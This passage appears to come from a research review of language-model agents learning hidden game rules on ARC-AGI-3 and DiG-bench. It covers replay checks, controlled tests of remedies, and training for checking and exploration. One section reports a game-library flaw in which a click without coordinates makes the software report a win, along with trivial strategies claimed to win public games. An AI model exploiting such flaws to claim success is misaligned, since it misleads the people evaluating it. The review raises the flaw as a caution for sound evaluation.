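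### Many programs fit one history

Replay can rule out programs that contradict the record, but it can't distinguish between programs that fit it. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Memento 3*. If every wall the agent has seen is in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" both explain the history, and their predictions differ only when a wall appears somewhere else.

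Every program that reproduces the whole history assigns that history a likelihood of 1, so replaying it doesn't change the odds between two such programs. An agent that treats a perfect replay as proof that its program is correct makes the same mistake as the agent that became 97% confident after five uninformative successes.

One of Schema's successes on DiG-bench shows how easily this can happen. In the game P-3, the agent must work out which strings of a, b, c and d satisfy a hidden rule. It can test strings without penalty before a quiz in which it loses a life for each wrong answer. On level 3, its first hypothesis was that accepted strings end in "a". When the game rejected "ba", the agent changed the rule to strings that start and end in "a". Then the game accepted "ac", so the agent switched to strings with more a's than b's. Three more queries were consistent with this rule, the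 program passed replay on all 107 transitions it could check, and the agent answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

The agent dropped two wrong rules quickly, and the query "ac" was a good negative test. But another rule also fits all 12 of its queries: a string must contain an "a" and have different numbers of a's and b's. The agent never tried a string such as "abb", which would have distinguished the two rules. Two of the eight quiz strings were of this kind, so an agent with the other rule would have lost two lives despite a perfect replay.

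The agent's rule was simpler, which may be why the agent chose it. Memento 3 explicitly asks the language model for the shortest rules and code that still pass replay. Simplicity is often a good guide in games, where designers tend to use a few general rules, but choosing the simpler rule doesn't test which rule is correct.

A wrong program can also steer the agent away from the evidence against it. Zhao and colleagues define R as the set of situations the agent reaches by following the program's plans, and E as the set in which the program would mispredict the result of its own next move. If R and E do not overlap, the agent never sees a mismatch, however wrong the program is elsewhere.

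The white plus in LS20 is an example of this. One program can open the goal at the first touch of the plus, while another requires the key to match. Both programs reproduce level 1 and lead the player along the same path. The first program goes wrong only on level 2, where it predicts a win that doesn't happen. The harness then stops the plan and records the failure.

Checking a program therefore helps most with the more serious form of lock-in, where the agent keeps a hypothesis that its history contradicts. Opus 4.7's click theory in KA59 would have failed a check on level 2 as soon as a click did not fill its target. The check helps much less when an agent has stopped testing its hypothesis, because the agent can keep choosing moves that its program predicts correctly.

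### Making the agent look for the difference

To find an experiment that discriminates between two explanations, the agent could write each as a program and use Schema's search tool to look for a situation in which the programs predict different results. However, the tools that Zeng and colleagues describe look for such a disagreement only if the agent sets it as a target.

Memento 3 can keep several programs, each with its own written rules, and check them all against one shared history. It picks one program at random and follows that program's plan until the plan succeeds or a prediction fails. On WA30, the public game that takes people the most actions, Memento 3 needed 597 actions with two programs and 899 with one. These figures come from one run of each setup on one game, and an earlier single-program agent needed only 645. Memento 3 doesn't choose moves on which its programs disagree,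 and it counts programs that produce the same plan as one option even if their rules differ.

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, direct the agent to actions with uncertain effects. Their system groups past moves by action, type of object and context, then gives each group a priority for further testing:

priority = 1 − (count of the most common outcome) / (1 + number of observations)

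An action tried once has a priority of 0.5. After nine tries with the same result, its priority falls to 0.1. After ten tries with two equally common results, its priority is 0.55. In a game without chance, mixed results mean that the agent is missing a distinction between situations, so they deserve attention. Because the priority doesn't depend on a list of rival explanations, it can also help the agent find a mistake that all its explanations share.

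Removing the part of the system that tracks this uncertainty lowered RHAE by 20 points. That part also affects how the agent structures its program, so better experiments may not explain the whole difference.

Courtis and colleagues also warn against committing to code too early. A program that returns a single prediction has to assume one cause even when the evidence doesn't yet show which of two is right, whereas a note can mention both. Their agent therefore keeps unfinished ideas in prose alongside the program.

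### General harnesses on the hardest DiG-bench games

Battleday and colleagues ran several general agent harnesses on the 20 DiG-bench games in the two hardest tiers and found no gain in discovery. In three cases, they could compare the same model with and without such a harness. Kimi K3 in Kimi Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro in PRO-LONG did no better than in the basic harness, where neither had won a game. Prime Agent with Claude Opus 5, which scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, did not improve on the 40% of DiG-bench games that Opus 5 won in the basic harness.

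The results for Kimi K3 and Gemini suggest that tools for running code and storing notes are not enough when a model can't find the rules at all. The Opus 5 result raises more doubt about Schema, because it shows that a harness can do extremely well on the public ARC-AGI-3 games without helping on harder discovery problems.

Schema improved on the basic harness in these two tiers, from four of the six public games to all six, in one set of runs at maximum effort. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of Battleday and colleagues, because Schema requires a predictive program and stops plans when the program fails, while the general harnesses let the agent decide whether to write or check one. But the comparison also used a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, and only the public games. Zeng and colleagues did not run GPT-6 Astra in Codex on DiG-bench, so their gain there could come from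 checked programs or from having a workspace and tools. Running Opus 5 in Schema on all 20 games would give a more direct comparison with Prime Agent.

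## Whether the remedies beat an untreated agent

When an agent fails, its designers can look for the step where it went wrong, change something there and run it again. A successful second run doesn't by itself show that the change helped, because a language model samples its replies and the agent might have succeeded on a second attempt without any change.

*MASIF* (2026) measures how often this happens in multi-agent systems. In one setup, where the agents solved mathematics problems, rerunning failed attempts from a faulty step without correcting it rescued 42.1% of them, and correcting the step brought no clear additional benefit. But in four of the seven setups, correcting the step rescued substantially more runs than rerunning alone.

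Testing a fix only on failed runs cannot show whether it breaks runs that would otherwise succeed. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) splits a run into two branches from the same state, adds a recovery step to one, and counts how often the step turns failure into success (a rescue) or success into failure (a harm). The average effect is the rescue rate minus the harm rate. A fix that rescues 20 of 100 runs and harms 15 others therefore raises the success rate by only five percentage points.

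The two branches should also differ only in the fix. In *ReplayRCA* (2026), the untreated branch repeats the agent's original action as a placebo and then continues with newly sampled replies. *AgentRewind* (2026) tests whether agents benefit from being able to return to an earlier point. It tells both versions of the agent that the last attempt failed, since that warning alone could otherwise explain an improvement.

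### Twenty continuations from one moment

Aioanei and colleagues make this kind of comparison on ARC-AGI-3. They replay a recorded game up to a chosen point and restore the board and the model's conversation, so the model still has its earlier ideas in context when it resumes. They then sample ten continuations with a remedy and ten without. Each continuation ends when the model completes the level or uses up its token budget, which is the same for both groups.

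In one round, the model resumed from four points in plays that had failed after it spent 82,000 to 127,000 tokens on the level. Without any fix, 19 of 40 continuations completed the level within 50,000 or 60,000 tokens. A useless fix tried once at one of these points would therefore have a nearly even chance of appearing to work.

The model recovered about half the time at these four points, so a replay in which it pursues a wrong idea until it loses may make it look more stuck than it was. However, the points are not a fair sample of lock-in, because Aioanei and colleagues chose them to test a cue about a hidden colour, not because the model held a wrong theory there.

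Ten continuations per group can reveal only large effects. An 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 50% to 70% would require about 93 per group. Twenty continuations took 20 to 35 minutes on the hardware used, so a test of that size would take three to five and a half hours for a single point.

### A cue about something the model had not seen

The harness shows the model pictures of the board from before and after a turn, so the model can miss a colour that appears only in between. On level 4 of the game VC33, the model played seven clicks in one turn. The fourth turned a bar orange and the fifth turned it grey again, so neither picture showed any orange. The model left this change out of its measurements and lost the level. With the cue, the harness adds a short note in such cases, giving the number of cells that had the colour, their location and how to retrieve the board from that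 moment.

| Decision point | Completed without the cue | Completed with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| VC33, first play (two rounds) | 9 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| VC33, another play | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| DC22 | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| WA30 | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| M0R0 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

A difference as large as that in the first row would arise by chance about one time in fifty. But Aioanei and colleagues discovered the gap in VC33 itself, and in the first round they had also switched on a second cue, about earlier animations. At the three points in other games, the model mentioned the colour in 29 of 30 continuations with the cue and 9 of 30 without it, yet each group completed 14 levels, perhaps because the colour did not matter in those games.

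Completion can also rise without the targeted mistake becoming less common. In LS20, the second cue described a strip that throws the player to the next wall. The model completed the level in 16 of 20 continuations with this cue and 12 of 20 without it, but the mistake that Aioanei and colleagues wanted to prevent, trying the goal before changing the key's colour, was equally common in both groups.

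### Advice, facts and summaries

A reminder to check is cheaper to write than a note about a particular fact. To compare the two, Aioanei and colleagues went back to points where the model had misread or miscalculated something. They sampled its next reply to three versions of the request: the original, one with five added sentences telling the model to check, and one with a computed note that supplied the fact it had overlooked. The table shows how often the next step matched that of a successful play:

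| Game | Unchanged | Advice to check | Computed note |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR25 | 14 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| R11L | 15 of 32 | 3 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| FT09, level 1 | 7 of 48 | 1 of 16 | 11 of 16 |
| FT09, level 2 | 2 of 32 | 0 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| TU93 | 3 of 32 | 2 of 16 | 4 of 16 |

With each row weighted equally, the match rate averaged 33% for the unchanged request, 23% with advice and 68% with a computed note. This supports the earlier concern about remedies that only add doubt. The model could use the right fact when given it, but did not find it when told to check.

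Whoever chose the notes already knew which fact the model had missed, but a harness in an unfamiliar game would not have that information. The wording also mattered. In another test, none of the model's 32 replies used either of two computed descriptions of an action that ended a level, but 10 of 16 replies used a human-written correction that addressed the model's own claim.

Improving the agent's next step also did not clearly improve its game scores. Aioanei and colleagues combined such notes with test actions, error reports for the model's own functions and an optional reset. They played the 25 public games 39 times with this package and 39 times without it. The average score was 19.19 with the package and 18.84 without it. The difference of 0.35 points had a standard error of 0.67, so the true effect probably lies between a loss of about one point and a gain of about 1.7. Most of the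 small lead came from two games they had used to develop the package.

In single runs on the competition's hidden games, the same two configurations had scored 20.38 with the package and 31.53 without it. Those two runs alone would have made the package look very harmful, but they don't strictly conflict with the other results because the games and server settings differed.

They also tried adding a summary to every turn, covering the effects of recent actions, blocked moves, similar figures and how the model had completed the previous level. On the competition's hardware, the model completed 43, 42 and 41 levels in three ten-game runs with summaries, and 45 in each of two runs without them. In a matched pair of runs, the harness had to cut the conversation 20 times with summaries and 13 times without. On another server, the counts were almost equal and sometimes slightly better with summaries.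 The evidence that summaries hurt performance is weak, but there is no sign of a benefit.

All these results come from one small model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next compressed to 4-bit weights, in one harness. A stronger model might use a summary better or notice the orange bar without help.

### Training the model to check its rules

Aioanei and colleagues also tried training the model to check its explanations, instead of adding text to the game. They had the model rewrite replies from recorded games to include two behaviours. One was comparing a rule, written as code, with the recorded moves. The other was responding to a surprise by comparing the expected result with the actual one and looking for a way to distinguish the possible explanations. They fine-tuned the model on 736 rewritten replies and had the original and fine-tuned versions play 30 new games, with 48 minutes for each.

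| | Unchanged model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules checked against the record | 12 of 68 (18%) | 559 of 678 (82%) |
| Surprises followed by a comparison and test | 4 of 75 (5%) | 42 of 597 (7%) |
| Median reply length in tokens | 378 | 1,370 |
| Levels completed | 141 | 55 |
| Games won | 22 | 7 |

The trained model learned to compare rules with the record, but it barely improved at responding to surprises. Most of the additional checks were such comparisons, which, like Schema's replay, cannot determine which of two rules is right when both fit the record.

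It is less clear why the model completed so many fewer levels. Its replies were more than three times as long, which matters under a time limit, and fine-tuning may have damaged other abilities. Aioanei and colleagues compared the trained model only with the unchanged one. A third model, trained on the same situations but with no checks in the replies, would help separate these explanations. Every training example also contained a check, so the training data included no case where acting at once was better.

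More checking would not have addressed every failure. In a review of 109 plays that got stuck, the main problem was a wrong theory of the level in 38, acting on an unchecked rule in 8, and finding the right idea but abandoning it in 13. A good test could have corrected some of the wrong theories, but general encouragement to doubt might have led agents to abandon the right idea more often. These categories are rough, since two readings of 32 plays agreed on the main problem in only 16.

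### Training the model to explore

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, reward exploration directly. For each environment, a program extracts a list of M checkpoints from the underlying simulation. They include places the agent can reach, objects it can find and actions that work on them. Exploration Checkpoint Coverage (ECC) is the share the agent discovers:

ECC = (number of checkpoints covered) / M

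The program checks coverage by matching text in the agent's observations and recording successful actions, so no language model has to judge it.

Ye and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, with a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model makes eight attempts at the same task, and training makes the attempts with above-average rewards more likely. The advantage of attempt i, which determines how strongly training favours it, is

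Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of rewards + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In task attempts, the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. In exploration attempts, the agent has no task and its reward is its ECC. The main method mixes five task attempts with every exploration attempt.

They tested the models on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextCraft, a crafting game with hidden recipes. Each model either started the task directly or first explored without a task and wrote a summary of what it found. The table shows average success rates:

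| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, direct | Qwen2.5-7B, after exploring | Qwen3-4B, direct | Qwen3-4B, after exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Compared with models trained on tasks only, which is the fair comparison, mixed training raised direct success by about three points, and the exploration phase added about two more. The untrained models did slightly worse after exploring, so time to explore doesn't help an agent that explores badly.

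Training on tasks alone also made the models explore less. Average checkpoint coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one bedroom, the model trained only on tasks stopped after looking around once, while the one with mixed training took 49 steps and covered 87% of the checkpoints. This may mainly affect small models, since Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5% without the mixed training.

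The success rates that show a gain from the exploration phase leave out the steps spent exploring, which ARC-AGI-3 would count. A short exploration phase can also be worse than none. When Ye and colleagues gave a model notes from a trained model's ten steps of exploration in ALFWorld, the success rate of the model receiving the notes fell, whichever trained model had written them.

An agent can also earn rewards for coverage without testing a hypothesis. In LS20, an agent could earn the checkpoint for the white plus by stepping on it once, but would earn nothing for stepping on it again, which would show whether it is an item or a switch. A reward aimed more directly at lock-in would credit actions that distinguish between rival explanations, but its designers would have to know which explanations the agent was considering.

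Mixed training did improve some behaviour. In failed direct runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63.4% with task training to 24.9% with mixed training, and recovery from errors rose from zero to 20.1%. Models with mixed training also did better on versions of ALFWorld in which Ye and colleagues had moved objects, added distractors or changed what an action requires. Changing what an action requires comes closest to creating an environment with unfamiliar rules.

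### Models that rewrite their own harness

Lehmann and Vahdati asked whether models could find and apply the fixes themselves. A model wrote a complete harness for ARC-AGI-3, used it to play five public games, read the records and revised the harness, then repeated the process once. They ran this three times for each of nine combinations of model and reasoning effort, producing 27 series of harnesses. They then tested every version on 20 other public games that had no influence on the revisions. The original harness served as the untreated agent.

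After two revisions, the average score rose by 8.42 points on the five games the models learned from and by 2.80 points on the other 20. The 95% interval for the 2.80-point gain runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the revisions may not have helped on average in those 20 games. Fifteen harnesses improved and twelve got worse.

Some of those changes were noise. When Lehmann and Vahdati ran one unchanged harness ten times on the same 20 games, its scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, and pairs of runs differed by 4.7 points on average. A difference of a few points between single runs of two ARC-AGI-3 harnesses is therefore weak evidence that one is better, and the same is true for ablations that run each version only once.

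All 54 revisions addressed a problem visible in the records, and every revised harness passed its basic tests, but this did not ensure improvement. One series of revisions replaced a continuous conversation with separate calls and a short notebook, among other changes. Its cost fell from $31.39 to $7.18 per game, but its score also fell, from 43.95 to 21.99. The lower score fits the earlier evidence that agents need their full history, although the other changes may have contributed.

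The models could have kept an earlier harness but never did. Lehmann and Vahdati calculated the effect of always choosing the version that scored highest on the five development games. The average gain on the other games would have been 4.53 points (interval 0.81 to 8.68), and five harnesses would have got worse instead of twelve. The researchers thought of this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a new test.

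Better harnesses were possible for at least some of these models. With Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort, the revised harnesses averaged 39.95 on the 20 games. Tycho, a harness developed under human direction, scored 100 on every public game with the same model and effort, but its developers used all 25 games to choose among their designs. GPT-6 Astra's own harnesses reached 92.6 to 97.6, which left little room for improvement.

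### Can simple tricks win the public games?

Many of these comparisons use the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, argues that these games cannot measure exploration because an agent can win all of them with simple strategies or by exploiting a software flaw. According to Liew, an agent can win ten games with a single blind action, five with a click after seeing what clicking does, and most of the others by repeating one action up to 200 times.

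Liew's own agent, AERA, has three phases. While exploring, a small language model writes down a hypothesis, its uncertainties and its next action. When the description of its uncertainties is short enough, the agent takes one to three actions meant to refute the hypothesis. If the hypothesis survives, the agent plans and acts, and it returns to exploring when something unexpected happens. The length of the description is a weak measure of uncertainty, because a model that is confidently wrong may have little uncertainty to describe. This rule could therefore let a locked-in agent stop exploring early.

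With Qwen2.5-0.5B and a single exploratory action, AERA solved four of the 25 games by Liew's count, while a version without exploration solved none. But that version could not act, because its planner required a hypothesis that only the exploration phase could supply. A plain ReAct loop with the same model is a better example of an untreated agent, and it solved eight games. Because it could explore throughout its 50 actions, comparing it with AERA doesn't isolate the effect of AERA's phases.

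"Solved" probably doesn't mean winning a game here, because *ARC-AGI-3* describes games with at least six levels, and no agent can complete six levels with one action. Liew's score for AERA, 0.2116, is exactly the average across 25 games if four receive the maximum of 1.15² and the other 21 receive zero. If the agent completed only the first level of those four games, the official formula would give it less than 1%.

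Other results also conflict with the claim. In Liew's own test, a random player with 200 actions per game solved none of the 25 games, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that ten of them can be won with a single action. Liew also reports that pressing one key 129 times wins LS20, although its levels require different changes to the key's shape, colour and orientation. The player has three lives and a limited number of moves in each, and 129 is three times 43, so the run may have used up all three lives and ended in a game-over state that the test counted as a win.

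The software flaw seems more plausible. Liew found that a click without coordinates causes an error in version 0.9.8 of the game library, which then reports a win. This worked in 18 games on a local computer, but Liew did not confirm it on the competition server. Liew excludes such wins from AERA's results. But the library logged an error just before AERA's success in FT09, one of the 18 games, so the flaw may explain at least that result.

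Researchers should therefore distrust a reported win that rests only on the local library's message. Lehmann and Vahdati guarded against this by replaying recorded games through the official service and checking that the scores agreed. The critique doesn't show that an agent can complete the later levels by luck. During development, ARC Prize ran random players for up to a million steps and required that they beat no level after the tutorial. A random player can win a first level, though, and does so in LS20 about once in 355 attempts.

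The public games are easier than the private ones, models may have seen them in training, and harness designers can study them. In one of ARC Prize's tests, a harness developed on a few public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but left it at 0% on BP35. Schema's near-perfect public scores are therefore good evidence that it can play those games, but weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

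Comparisons between a treated and an untreated agent are less vulnerable to distortion from the choice of games, since both agents play the same ones. If the games are easy or familiar, both will do well, and a useful remedy may appear to make little difference. But a harness designed around the public games can still gain an advantage on them that it would lose on other games.

### When a check is worth its cost

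A check is worthwhile if the probability that it changes the agent's plan, multiplied by the benefit of that change, exceeds what the agent loses by checking. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) study this trade-off in *Calibrate-Then-Act* with a simple game. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and each time the agent looks inside a box, the prize's value is multiplied by a discount γ between 0 and 1.

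With two boxes, looking inside one settles the question, so an agent that looks first has an expected reward of γ. If it guesses at once, its expected reward is p, the probability of the box it thinks more likely. It should therefore look when p is below γ. With γ = 0.9, an agent should look if it is 80% sure but not if it is 95% sure.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett give the same threshold for any number of boxes, but it doesn't always hold. Suppose three boxes have probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and γ is 0.6. Guessing at once is worth 0.50. Looking in the likeliest box first is worth 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48, because the agent may need a second look. A check that leaves several explanations possible is worth less than one that leaves only one.

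The threshold also requires realistic probabilities. In a question-answering task, the model's stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.618. Correcting it with results from earlier questions reduced the error to 0.029. The agent receives the corrected probability before deciding whether to look up information. An agent in a new game has no earlier results from that game, but a harness could record how often rules failed in other games after the model had called them certain.

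Checking a rule early in ARC-AGI-3 may reduce the score only slightly. The official baseline for the first level of LS20 is 22 actions, and a player who otherwise matches the baseline loses only 1.7 points of the game score by making the eight extra moves in the earlier example. Suppose a wrong rule would stop the player on level 3, while the right one would let them finish every level at the baseline. Finding the right rule would then add about 89 points, so the check raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finding that rule by more than about two percentage points. For a player who could finish only the first four levels even with the right rule, the gain is 25 points, and the check must increase that chance by more than about seven percentage points.

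Checks against the record use tokens but no actions. With a budget of 50,000 tokens, the unchanged model in the fine-tuning experiment could write about 132 replies of median length, and the trained model about 36. To match the unchanged model within that budget, the trained model would have to achieve 3.6 times as much per reply.

Text that stays in the conversation also takes up space in every later turn. The harness that Aioanei and colleagues used keeps about 118,000 tokens. If it added a 500-token summary to each of 100 turns, the summaries would fill 42% of that space and push out the model's own earlier work. The colour cue appeared in 48 of 4,510 turns, so it took up almost no room. A harness that compares every prediction with the result can also use little space if it adds text only when a prediction fails.
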